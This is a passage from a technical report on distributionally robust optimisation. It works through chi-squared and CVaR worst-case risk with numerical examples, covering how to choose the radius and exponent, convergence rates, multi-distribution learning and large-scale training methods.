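The best value of $\eta$ comes from the minimisation, not from the developer, and depends on the radius and the model's losses, so no example is permanently excluded from the objective. If a new model does badly on examples that the old model handled well, their losses rise above the threshold and they count again.

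### The 90/10 population

Model A has a loss of 1 on the majority and 5 on the minority, which makes up 10% of the population. Take $k=2$ and $\rho=0.5$, and suppose that the adversary raises the minority's share to 40%. Each minority example then has weight 4 and each majority example has weight $0.6/0.9$, or 2/3. The halved chi-squared divergence is

$$\tfrac12\left[0.1\times3^2+0.9\times\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\right]=0.5$$

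which uses up the whole radius. The worst-case risk is $0.6\times1+0.4\times5=2.6$.

To get the same number from the dual, note that $c_2(0.5)=\sqrt2$ and try $\eta=0.2$. The losses exceed this threshold by 0.8 and 4.8, so

$$\sqrt2\times\sqrt{0.9\times0.8^2+0.1\times4.8^2}+0.2=\sqrt{5.76}+0.2=2.6$$

No other $\eta$ gives a smaller value. The excesses of 0.8 and 4.8 are in the ratio 1:6, as are the weights of 2/3 and 4.

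The table repeats the calculation for other radii. The thresholds are those for model A.

| Radius $\rho$ | Threshold $\eta$ | Minority's share in the worst case | Worst-case risk of model A | Worst-case risk of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | none | 10% | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| 0.02 | −4.6 | 16% | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| 0.125 | −1.0 | 25% | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 70% | 3.80 | 1.85 |
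| 4.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 5.00 | 2.00 |

For the smallest radii, the threshold lies far below every loss, so all the weights are close to 1. The threshold rises with the radius and reaches the majority's loss of 1 at a radius of 4.5. From that radius on, the majority has no weight and the worst-case risk stays at 5. A radius of about 0.01 is enough for DRO to select model B, because it raises the minority's share past the 14% at which the two models tie.

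The exponent matters as well. At $\rho=0.5$, model A's worst-case risk is 2.78 for $k=1.5$ and 2.14 for $k=4$.

Comparing these numbers with other work requires checking whether the chi-squared divergence is defined with a factor of one half. Without the half, the radii 0.5 and 4.5 become 1 and 9. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) defines the chi-squared ball without the half but multiplies by $\sqrt{1+2r}$, the constant for the halved version, instead of $\sqrt{1+r}$. Its objective therefore corresponds to a ball of twice the stated radius.

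### The link to variance

There is a quicker route to 2.6 and 5. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that for $k=2$, as long as no weight has to go below zero,

$$\mathcal{R}_2(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;X)]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell(\theta;X))}$$

Model A's losses have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the formula gives $1.4+1.2=2.6$ at $\rho=0.5$ and $1.4+3\times1.2=5$ at $\rho=4.5$. In that paper the radius shrinks as the sample grows, because it is meant to allow for sampling error. Kuhn and colleagues add that most other f-divergences behave like chi-squared when the radius is small, so a modest amount of robustness is often equivalent to a penalty on the spread of the losses.

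One reason not to penalise the standard deviation directly is that it can be non-convex in $\theta$ even when the loss is convex. The 2016 paper plots the standard deviation of $|\theta-X|$ for $X$ spread evenly over the five integers from −2 to 2. The curve has two equally low dips, on either side of a bump at zero. The worst-case risk, by contrast, is convex whenever the loss is.

A large penalty on the spread can also make a model's score worse when its losses fall. At $\rho=12.5$ the variance formula gives model A a score of 7.4, although nobody has a loss above 5. If the majority's loss fell from 1 to 0 and the minority's stayed the same, the score would rise to 8. The worst-case risk would be 5 in both cases, and it can never rise when every loss stays the same or falls.

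### How the fitted model moves

With two candidate models, DRO can only switch from one to the other. When the developer fits a parameter, the solution can move gradually. In the earlier example of 90 records equal to 0 and 10 equal to 10, ERM estimates 1 and DRO moves the estimate towards 5. Let the loss of an estimate $\theta$ on a record $y$ be $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$.

Under CVaR at a level $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1, the worst fraction $\alpha$ contains the whole minority for any estimate below 5, and the majority fills the rest. The minority's share of that fraction is $0.1/\alpha$, and the best estimate for such a mix is its mean, $1/\alpha$. This rises from 1 at $\alpha=1$ to 2 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 5 at $\alpha=0.2$. The estimate stays at 5 for smaller $\alpha$, because above 5 the majority would have the larger errors and fill the worst fraction, pushing the estimate back down. The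 method doesn't need group labels because the losses are enough to separate the groups. At $\theta=1$, the minority's loss is 40.5 and the majority's is 0.5.

Real groups are noisier than this. Duchi and Namkoong analyse a version in which every value has normally distributed noise with variance 1, and they prove that the CVaR solution still tends to 5 as $\alpha$ falls to 0. Solving this example numerically shows how quickly the solution approaches 5.

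| Level $\alpha$ | Estimate without noise | Estimate with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 4.7 |

Noise slows the estimate's move towards 5 because the majority has outliers of its own. When the estimate is 5, both groups have the same spread of errors, but the majority is nine times as large, so most of the worst cases are majority members with unusually low values. They pull the estimate back towards 0. The proof depends on even more extreme errors. The tails of a normal distribution fall so quickly that, among extreme enough errors, the group whose mean is even slightly further from the estimate outnumbers the other, however small it is. The estimate is therefore stable only at 5, where it is equally far from both means. If the noise had tails that fell like a power of the distance, the larger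 group would still outnumber the smaller one among extreme errors, and this argument would fail.

With more groups and several dimensions, the limit is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group means. The groups' sizes don't affect it, so a group that makes up one person in a million has as much influence on the limit as the majority, which may be more protection than a developer wants.

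Hashimoto and colleagues give a starker example that uses absolute error as the loss, with 90% of the data in a group centred at −1 and 10% in a group centred at 1. ERM returns a median, which is close to −1, so it nearly ignores the minority. Their chi-squared objective gives an estimate close to 0, halfway between the groups, because points near the estimate have losses below the threshold and the distant minority gets extra weight.

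Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar limit for linear regression when each group has its own coefficients. As $\alpha$ falls to 0, the solution tends to the coefficients that minimise the largest group error, where a group's error includes its noise. If some groups are much noisier than others, this can worsen the fit for the less noisy groups, even though no choice of coefficients can remove the noise. For example, with one input of variance 1 and true slopes of 0 in the majority and 10 in the minority, equal noise gives a limiting slope of 5. If the noise variance is 1 in the majority and 41 in the minority, the limit is 7, where both groups have an expected squared error of 50 ($49+1$ and $9+41$).

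Duchi and Namkoong ran a simulation with 1,000 training points, in which 90% of the population had the coefficients (1, 1) and the other 10% had (1, 0.1). ERM had the lowest average loss and the highest minority loss. A benchmark that used the group labels and the true coefficients had a low minority loss but a high average loss. The DRO models, fitted without group labels, fell between the two, and changing $k$ and $\rho$ moved them closer to one or the other.

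### When the robust and ordinary solutions coincide

Sometimes one model $\theta_\star$ is no more likely than any other $\theta$ to have a loss above $t$, whatever the threshold $t$. This is called stochastic dominance. The adversary then cannot push the expected loss of $\theta_\star$ higher than it can push that of any other model, so $\theta_\star$ minimises the average loss and, for every f-divergence and radius, the worst-case risk.

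Duchi and Namkoong show that linear regression can meet this condition. Suppose the linear model is correct, with $Y=X^\top\theta_\star+\varepsilon$, and that for every input the noise $\varepsilon$ has a symmetric distribution with a single peak at zero. With the true coefficients, the prediction error is the noise itself. With any other coefficients, it is the noise plus a shift that depends on the input. Shifting a symmetric, single-peaked distribution away from zero leaves less of it inside an interval centred on zero, so the shift can only make large errors more common. The true coefficients therefore give the lowest probability of exceeding any error threshold. The same holds when inputs and outcome are jointly normal with mean zero, because every linear model then has normally distributed errors and least squares gives them the smallest variance.

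This concerns the whole population. With a finite sample, the two methods generally give different estimates, and Duchi and Namkoong note that the robust method may be less efficient, meaning it needs more data for the same precision.

The symmetry condition also matters. The values 0 and 10 from the earlier example fit the model $Y=1+\varepsilon$, where the noise is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. The noise averages zero, so the model is correct in the usual sense, but DRO moves the estimate away from 1 because it treats lopsided noise the same way as a second group.

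Classification offers a less welcome case. Under the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversary can only shift weight from correct answers to mistakes. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, build on a 2018 result by Hu and colleagues that the worst-case error rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate $p$. For $k=2$ it is

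$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}$$

until it reaches 1. At $\rho=0.5$, an error rate of 10% becomes 40%, and 20% becomes 60%. Since the worst-case rate never falls as $p$ rises, any classifier with the fewest training errors also solves the DRO problem. The only difference is that DRO cannot rank classifiers whose worst-case error rates have both reached 100%.

Suppose one classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, all of them in a minority that makes up 10% of the population, and another is wrong on 11% of cases in every group. The first is wrong for everyone in the minority, but an f-divergence ball does not favour the second at any radius. An uncertainty set built from labelled groups would favour the second, because its worst-group error is 11%, compared with 100% for the first.

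Developers rarely train on the 0–1 loss, because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient methods can't use it. They use smoother substitutes such as the logistic loss or the hinge loss. The hinge loss is zero for answers that are correct by a wide enough margin and grows steadily as answers get worse. Two classifiers with the same error rate can have very different logistic or hinge losses, so DRO can select a different classifier from ERM. This happened in Duchi and Namkoong's tilted-plane simulation, which used the hinge loss.

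## Setting the degree of robustness and counting its cost in data

The developer has to choose two numbers in the objective derived above, the radius $\rho$ and the exponent $k$. A larger radius or a lower exponent gives more protection but makes the worst-case risk harder to estimate from a sample. Duchi and Namkoong consider the lack of guidance on these choices the most important limitation of their framework.

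### From a subpopulation size to a radius

Suppose a developer wants the model to work for any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. A distribution consisting only of such a subpopulation gives its members weight $1/\alpha$ and everyone else weight 0. For $k=2$, its divergence from the training distribution is

$$\tfrac12\left[\alpha\left(\tfrac1\alpha-1\right)^2+(1-\alpha)\right]=\frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}$$

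The ball therefore contains every subpopulation of size $\alpha$ or more when the radius $\rho$ is at least $(1-\alpha)/(2\alpha)$. Protecting subpopulations as small as 10% takes a radius of 4.5, the radius at which model A's worst-case risk reached 5 in the earlier table. Extending that protection to 1% subpopulations takes a radius of 49.5. A radius of $\rho$ covers subpopulations down to a size of $1/(1+2\rho)$.

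This calculation assumes that members and non-members never have identical examples. If they do, the weights are more even, but none exceeds $1/\alpha$. The average squared weight is then at most $1/\alpha$ times the average weight, which is 1, so the same radius is enough. The argument also works for other exponents, where the average $k$-th power of the weights is at most $\alpha^{-(k-1)}$ and the radius has to satisfy

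$$\rho\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^{-(k-1)}-1}{k(k-1)}$$

Duchi and Namkoong use the same threshold in a proof about losses that take only two values. The worst-case risk equals the higher value exactly when that value is common enough for the ball to contain a distribution under which the loss always takes it.

The table gives the radius for two subpopulation sizes. The last column shows the largest share the adversary can give a 1% subpopulation when the radius is set to cover 10% subpopulations.

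| Exponent $k$ | Radius for 10% | Radius for 1% | Largest share of a 1% subpopulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 12 | 42% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 49.5 | 31% |
| 4 | 83 | 83,333 | 18% |

The size of subpopulation that a radius covers depends on the exponent $k$. A radius of 4.6 covers subpopulations as small as 1% under KL but only about 10% under chi-squared. Once the developer has fixed the size to protect, $k$ determines how much the objective also responds to smaller subpopulations. CVaR at level 0.1 responds least, giving a 1% subpopulation at most 10% of the total weight. A low $k$ makes sense if very small subpopulations matter and the developer trusts the extreme values in the data. If those values are likely to be recording errors, a higher $k$ or CVaR is safer.

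The radius doesn't always need to be large enough to cover a subpopulation completely. Duchi and Namkoong simulated a regression problem with 2,000 training points in which one input had an additional effect only in the top 5% of its range. They used radii from 0.001 to 4.5. At $k=2$, even the largest radius doesn't completely cover a 5% subpopulation, though it lets the adversary raise that subpopulation's share to 70%. As the radius grew, the loss at the 90th percentile fell and the average loss rose slightly.

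The radius can also be too large. When they trained classifiers to recognise 120 dog breeds, accuracy on the breeds that ERM handled worst improved as the radius increased to $\rho=10$, then declined at larger radii, which they suspect were too conservative.

### Rare losses and the rate of convergence

So far the calculations have used the whole population. In practice the developer has $n$ examples and minimises the worst-case risk over a ball around the sample, which gives a model $\hat\theta_n$. For losses between 0 and some maximum $M$, and under a limit on how complex the set of models can be, Duchi and Namkoong bound how far this model falls short of the best achievable worst-case risk in the population:

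$$\mathcal{R}_k(\hat\theta_n)-\inf_\theta\mathcal{R}_k(\theta)\ \le\ C\,n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}\quad\text{up to logarithmic factors}$$

Here $k_*=k/(k-1)$ is the exponent on the losses in the dual form, and $C$ depends on the problem but not on $n$. The proof first bounds the estimation error for a single model, then extends the bound to all models at once by covering the set of models with a finite number of representatives. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same power of $n$, meaning that for any method, some distribution makes the error at least this large, up to a constant factor.

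To see where the slow rates come from, suppose a model has a loss of $M$ for one person in 10,000 and 0 for everyone else. The average loss is only $M/10{,}000$, but the worst-case risk is much higher because the adversary can multiply that person's weight. At $\rho=0.5$, the worst-case risk is 1% of $M$ for $k=2$ and about 5% for $k=1.2$. A sample of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with the high loss. Such a sample looks the same as one from a population in which that loss never occurs and the worst-case risk is zero, so no method can use it to give the right answer for both populations.

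A sample of size $n$ can likewise miss a loss that affects one person in $n$, and that loss changes the worst-case risk by an amount proportional to $n^{-1/k_*}$. For $k$ above 2, the ordinary sampling error, which is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, is larger and dominates, so the bound contains $\max(k_*,2)$.

| Exponent $k$ | $k_*$ | Error proportional to | Data needed to halve the error | Worst-case risk of the one-in-10,000 loss |
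|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/3 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | 0.16% of $M$ |
| 2 | 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | 1.0% of $M$ |
| 1.5 | 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times | 2.6% of $M$ |
| 1.2 | 6 | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times | 5.2% of $M$ |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data at $k=2$ and a million times as much at $k=1.2$. This is a good reason to start with $k=2$, the lowest exponent at which the error still falls at the usual rate.

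The amount of extra data needed for a larger radius is less certain. At $k=2$, going from 10% to 1% subpopulations multiplies the data requirement by 11 in the lower bound and by 100 in the upper bound. The lower figure is roughly what one would expect if only data from the protected subpopulation were informative. Duchi and Namkoong's two bounds match in their dependence on $n$ but not on the number of parameters, so the data requirement for models with many parameters is also uncertain.

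A developer also can't use the upper bound to calculate a sample size. With $k=2$, $\rho=4.5$ and a million examples, the bound on the estimation error for one fixed model, at 90% confidence, is about 1.2 times $M$. The error cannot exceed $M$, so the bound gives no information at that sample size. It is still useful for showing how the error changes with $n$.

Researchers have since looked for settings with faster convergence. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) studies how to learn rules for choosing actions from records of past decisions. It proves fast rates, meaning errors that shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, for both KL and chi-squared balls. Duchi and Namkoong's finite-sample guarantees don't cover KL because they require $k>1$. The fast-rate proofs rely on the stability of the dual variables, which correspond to $\eta$ and $\lambda$ in the derivation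 above.

### Why the usual rate can still appear

Duchi and Namkoong also prove a result that seems to conflict with the slow rates. Under certain conditions, the fitted parameters are asymptotically normal, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for any $k>1$:

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta_\star)\ \to\ \mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$$

Here $\theta_\star$ minimises the worst-case risk in the population, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that one can estimate from the data. A developer can use this result to calculate confidence intervals for the parameters.

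The lower bound applies to the hardest population at each sample size, so the rare loss may affect one person in 10,000 when $n$ is 10,000 and one in a million when $n$ is a million. Asymptotic normality instead concerns a single population that stays the same as $n$ grows. If the loss affects one person in 10,000 in that population, a sample of a million will include about 100 such people, give or take 10. For $k=1.2$ the worst-case risk is roughly proportional to the sixth root of the loss's frequency, so a 10% error in the frequency causes an error of less than 2% in the risk. Beyond that sample size, more data reduces the error at the usual rate.

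The normal limit doesn't show how large the sample must be before this happens, and a developer who has never seen the rare loss can't tell from the data that it is missing. The limit also requires the average $2k_*$-th power of the loss to be finite, which becomes more demanding as $k$ falls. The condition applies to the fourth power at $k=2$ and the twelfth at $k=1.2$. The population must also have a unique best model, and the dual objective must be smooth and strictly curved around it.

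### Fixed and shrinking radii

Many papers on f-divergence DRO use a radius of $\rho/n$ instead of $\rho$ to guard against sampling error, which shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows. A fixed radius $\rho$ guards against a shift in the population, which does not go away when the developer collects more data.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show how to choose $\rho$ for a shrinking radius to get a confidence interval for the lowest expected loss that any model can achieve. The upper end is the smallest worst-case risk over the ball. The lower end uses the most favourable distribution in the ball instead of the worst. If $\rho$ is 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the interval contains the true value in 95% of large samples, provided the best model is unique. For a 95% upper limit alone, $\rho$ is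 2.71. The chi-squared function in this report is half of theirs, so the corresponding values here are 1.92 and 1.35.

With these values, the worst-case risk is close to the familiar formula for the upper limit, the sample average plus 1.645 standard errors. The table applies this formula to models A and B, assuming that exactly 10% of the sample belongs to the minority.

| Sample size and radius | Minority's share in the worst case | Model A | Model B |
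|---|---|---|---|
| 100, radius 1.35/100 | 14.9% | 1.60 | 1.57 |
| 1,000, radius 1.35/1,000 | 11.6% | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| 100,000, radius 1.35/100,000 | 10.2% | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Any size, radius 4.5 | 100% | 5.00 | 2.00 |

With 100 records the method selects model B, because the minority's true share might exceed 14%, the share at which the two models tie. With more than about 130 records it selects model A, as ERM does. A developer who wanted to protect the minority from a high loss would lose that protection by collecting more data.

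The shrinking radius is useful for a developer who expects no shift, because the variance penalty described earlier then favours models whose average loss can be estimated accurately from the sample. In their 2016 paper on this penalty, Duchi and Namkoong show that, with high probability, the selected model comes close to the best available trade-off between low average loss and low variance. The chance of failure falls exponentially with $\rho$, so here $\rho$ sets a level of confidence. They construct an example in which the excess loss falls like $(\log n)/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for ERM. However, the penalty adds a harmful bias of order $\sqrt{\rho/n}$ in standard estimation problems where the statistical model is correct.

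One can also derive a fixed radius without expecting any shift. Blanchet and colleagues describe a 2021 result by Van Parys and co-authors, who require that the probability of underestimating the expected loss fall exponentially as the sample grows. The least conservative estimate that meets this requirement comes from solving a DRO problem with a fixed radius, based on a form of KL divergence. Blanchet and colleagues consider the requirement too pessimistic for statistical inference, because a confidence interval with a fixed error probability can become narrower as data accumulate, while a fixed radius keeps the estimate away from the true value however large the sample. This objection is fair if sampling error is the only concern, but it doesn't apply to a developer who expects the population to change.

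### Tuning on proxy subpopulations

If the developer can't name a subpopulation size, ordinary validation won't help much. Choosing $k$ and $\rho$ by average loss on randomly held-out data favours models close to ERM, because ERM minimises average loss. Duchi and Namkoong suggest two ways to use the variation within the available data as a stand-in for future shifts.

The first needs only the training data. The developer sorts the examples by outcome into five equal-sized groups, holds out 20% of each, and combines the rest into one training set. The developer then fits a model on that set for each combination of $k$ and $\rho$, scores each model by its average loss on the held-out group where it does worst, and keeps the model with the lowest score.

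The second method requires a small additional sample from a subpopulation known to fare worse than average. The developer fits the same range of models and keeps the one with the lowest loss on that sample, hoping it will also do well on other subpopulations of similar size.

Duchi and Namkoong first tested the sorting method on the simulation with two hidden groups described earlier. The published paper gives the groups different coefficients, but their preprint gives (1, 1) for both, which must be a misprint. The sorting method had a lower loss than ERM on the minority group and only a very slightly higher average loss.

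Their other simulation had a continuous range of groups. The first coefficient was always 1, and the second was $0.1+0.9G$, where $G$ varied from 0 to 1 and low values were less common. They judged the models on the extreme case $G=0$, which never occurred in training. The sorting method again balanced average performance against minority performance, though they call its choice somewhat conservative. For the second method, they drew 100 additional examples with $G=0.5$. The model it selected did well on the extreme group and gave up little average performance, even though, as they point out, $G=0.5$ is far from that group.

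That success is less surprising given the coefficients. The second coefficient in the additional sample is $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. This is also the midpoint between 0.1 and 1, so a model with this coefficient minimises the loss of the worst group. ERM's coefficient in a large sample would be 0.64, because $G$ averages 0.6. Duchi and Namkoong chose the model that fitted the additional sample best, which was also the one closest to the minimax solution. The simulation therefore doesn't show what happens when the model that best fits the additional sample is far from the minimax solution, as it might be if a real subpopulation is worse off for reasons specific to it.

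Sorting by outcome has a different weakness when outcomes are noisy. Suppose the true relation is $y=x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and normal with variance 1. The fifth of cases with the highest outcomes contains many with positive noise, so even the correct model predicts too low there. The opposite happens in the lowest fifth. A slope of 1.37 gives the best score on the worst of the five groups, although the true slope is 1. The damage is limited because the method only chooses among models fitted by DRO, and in this example their slopes all tend to 1 as the sample grows. The noise in Duchi and Namkoong's simulations had a variance of only 0.01, so this problem hardly arose.

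Neither method extends the guarantee beyond the ball that the chosen $k$ and $\rho$ define.

### When the size of the shift is known

A developer sometimes knows roughly how much conditions will change, for instance because demand has shifted by similar amounts in past years. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study how to use this information with Wasserstein balls. They note that most earlier guarantees either assume a radius that shrinks to zero or bound the worst-case loss over the ball. They instead bound the excess loss on one target distribution $P_T$, meaning the model's expected loss on $P_T$ minus the lowest possible expected loss there.

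Their bound has two terms that depend on the radius $r$. If $D$ is the Wasserstein distance (with $p=1$) between the training and target distributions, and the loss changes by at most $L$ when an example moves one unit, the terms are

$$L\,(D-r)_+\ +\ \Lambda_r$$

The first term accounts for the part of the shift that lies outside the ball, and it reaches zero when $r=D$. The second term, which robust training adds to the bound, is the amount by which the worst distribution in the ball raises the expected loss of the model that is best for the training population. It grows with $r$. The rest of the bound is the difference between the lowest possible losses on the two distributions, plus a sampling error that falls as $1/\sqrt n$. For ERM, the first two terms reduce to $LD$.

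Since $\Lambda_r$ is at most $Lr$, the bound for DRO is never worse than the bound for ERM as long as $r$ is at most $D$, apart from small differences in the sampling error. The DRO bound is better only if the model that is best in training is less sensitive to movement than $L$ allows. In Li and colleagues' example of the limiting case, the loss is $|1-xz|$, the developer chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, and $z$ is always 1 in training. ERM chooses $x=1$, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. The analysis supports setting the radius to the expected size of the shift, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting model will beat ERM.

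They compare DRO with robust satisficing, a method in which the developer sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The method then selects the model whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training data. In their analysis, and in simulations of a retailer stocking two products, DRO performs better when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

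### The cost of learning from several known distributions

When groups are labelled, the developer only has to estimate the average loss for each group, rather than find rare high losses in a pooled sample. Theorists call this task multi-distribution learning. The learner can draw examples from $m$ distributions and wants a classifier whose worst error across them is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the set of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way.

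Learning a classifier from a class of VC dimension $d$ on a single distribution takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Drawing that many from each of $m$ distributions takes $md/\varepsilon^2$ in total. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) explains that a learner needs far fewer if it decides where to sample as training proceeds. For a finite set of classifiers, the additional distributions then add about $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples instead of multiplying the total by $m$. The paper leaves open whether $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for classifiers of VC dimension $d$, which would match the known lower bound. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs about this many, up to logarithms and a further factor that grows more slowly than any power of $m/\varepsilon$.

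With ten distributions, a VC dimension of 1,000 and an error tolerance of 0.05, the simple approach takes about 4 million examples and the adaptive one about 400,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The adaptive figure is about the same as for learning from one distribution. Halving the tolerance multiplies each of these figures by 4, whereas with an f-divergence ball it can multiply the number of examples by 64.

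*The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) describes an earlier algorithm, with a weaker guarantee, that shows where the saving comes from:

1. Start with an equal mixture of the distributions.
2. Draw examples from the current mixture and find the classifier with the lowest average loss on them.
3. Draw a smaller test sample from every distribution and measure the classifier's loss on each.
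4. Increase the share of the distributions with high losses, and return to step 2.

All the distributions share the large samples in step 2. Only the test samples in step 3 have to be drawn separately for each distribution, and estimating one classifier's loss takes far fewer examples than learning a classifier. The algorithm returns all the classifiers it has found and picks one at random for each prediction.

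The saving depends on being able to request more examples from any distribution during training. A company can do this by paying for new recordings of a particular accent, but a hospital with a fixed archive can't.

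## Solving the minimax problem on large datasets

Ordinary training scales to large datasets because the gradient on a few random examples is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss. This does not hold for the worst-case risk, because an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with all the others. A developer can compute the weights from the whole dataset, use the dual form to turn the objective back into an average, or compute the weights within each batch and accept some error. Below, $N$ is the number of training examples and $n$ is the number in a batch.

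### Weights from the whole dataset

The full-batch method computes the loss of every training example, finds the adversary's weights, and takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss. For CVaR, finding the weights only requires sorting the losses, because the $\alpha N$ examples with the largest losses share all the weight equally.

For the halved chi-squared ball, the weights are proportional to $(\ell_i-\eta)_+$, so the only unknown is the threshold $\eta$. The adversary uses up the whole radius, which means that the average squared weight equals $1+2\rho$:

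$$\frac{\frac1N\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}{\left(\frac1N\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\right)^2}=1+2\rho$$

The left-hand side never falls as $\eta$ rises, so bisection can find the threshold. For model A, with losses of 1 and 5 in the 90/10 population, a radius of 0.5 makes the target 2. At $\eta=0$ the average squared weight is 1.73, which is too low, and at $\eta=0.5$ it is 2.78, which is too high. The midpoint, 0.25, gives 2.09, which is still too high, so the next guess is 0.125. The guesses converge to 0.2, the threshold found earlier.

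The gradient step can treat the weights as constants because they already maximise the reweighted loss, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on it. Duchi and Namkoong used this method for datasets of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For smaller problems, they passed the dual form to a general-purpose interior-point solver for convex optimisation.

Bisection takes little compute because it only needs the list of losses. Most of the compute goes into the gradients, since each step needs up to $N$ of them. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) put the total at about $N/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case risk on the training data. Ordinary stochastic training needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the size of the dataset. The sampling error discussed in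 the previous section is in addition to $\varepsilon$.

### Stochastic descent on the dual

The dual form of CVaR is an average over examples of $\eta+\frac1\alpha(\ell-\eta)_+$, so a developer can draw one example at a time and use its unbiased gradient estimate to update both the model and the threshold $\eta$. At $\alpha=0.1$, if the example's loss is above $\eta$, the model takes a gradient step ten times the usual size and $\eta$ goes up by 9 units. If the loss is below $\eta$, the model stays the same and $\eta$ goes down by 1 unit. These changes to $\eta$ balance out when a tenth of the losses are above it.

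The weakness of this method is noise. If $\eta$ is too low, most examples trigger a step ten times the usual size. Levy and colleagues' bound therefore grows with $1/\alpha^2$, whereas the best possible bound grows with $1/\alpha$. In their experiments on recognising digits, dual descent did about as well as their own batch method at $\alpha=0.02$, but increasingly worse than it as they lowered $\alpha$ to 0.0002.

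The chi-squared ball causes more serious trouble. Its single-threshold formula takes the square root of an average, and the square root of a batch average is a biased estimate. To get back to a plain average one has to keep the second multiplier, $\lambda$, and minimise the average of

$$\frac{(\ell-\eta)_+^2}{2\lambda}+\lambda\left(\rho+\tfrac12\right)+\eta$$

For model A at $\rho=0.5$, the best values are $\eta=0.2$ and $\lambda=1.2$. At these values, a minority example gets weight 4 and contributes a derivative of −7 with respect to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.1, the same example gets weight 48 and the derivative is −1,151. One such example can move both the model and $\lambda$ far from their best values. Kuhn and colleagues say that stochastic gradient methods on the dual are known to be unstable, and Levy and colleagues cite a 2016 report that the method fails to converge in practice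 for this ball.

One remedy is to fix $\eta$. Minimising the square root is then the same as minimising the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$, which ordinary stochastic training can do. Hashimoto and colleagues alternated between training the model this way and searching for a better $\eta$.

Another remedy is to fix $\lambda$ and drop the radius. The adversary can then choose any weights, but its objective falls by $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence. Levy and colleagues recommend tuning $\lambda$ directly on validation data when there is no particular reason to choose a given $\rho$. But the same $\lambda$ can correspond to different radii for different models. With $\lambda=1.2$, the adversary raises the minority's share to 40% for model A, as it would with a radius of 0.5. For model B, whose losses of 1.5 and 2 are closer together, it raises the share only to 14%, which corresponds to a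 radius of about 0.008. A developer who wants to guarantee performance for subpopulations of a given size should still check the final model with the radius that covers them.

Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, avoid the dual by storing a weight for every training example. Their algorithm draws examples according to the current weights, then updates both the model and the weights. Special data structures keep the cost of each iteration to the order of $\log N$, but the number of iterations can grow with $N$. When Levy and colleagues tried methods of this kind, they were faster than batch methods on 60,600 digits and much slower on 1.2 million photographs. (When groups have labels, the adversary needs only one weight per group, which multiplicative updates can maintain cheaply.)

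### The worst case inside each batch

Levy and colleagues' main method treats each batch as if it were the whole dataset. It draws $n$ examples, finds the worst-case weights for them, and takes a gradient step on the reweighted batch loss. For CVaR, this means training on the highest losses in each batch, a technique that other researchers had proposed without connecting it to CVaR.

The batch estimate of the worst-case risk is too low on average. For model A at $\alpha=0.1$, the true CVaR is 5. In a batch of 10, the worst tenth is the single highest loss. That loss is 5 if the batch includes anyone from the minority and 1 if it doesn't, which happens with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. The expected estimate is therefore

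$$0.65\times5+0.35\times1\approx3.6$$

A batch of 100 almost always includes minority members, but often fewer than ten, so some of the ten worst losses come from the majority. Batches with more than ten minority members can't make up for this, because the estimate never exceeds 5.

| Batch size | Chance of no minority example | Minority's average share of the weight | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
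| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 83% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 88% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 96% | 4.85 |

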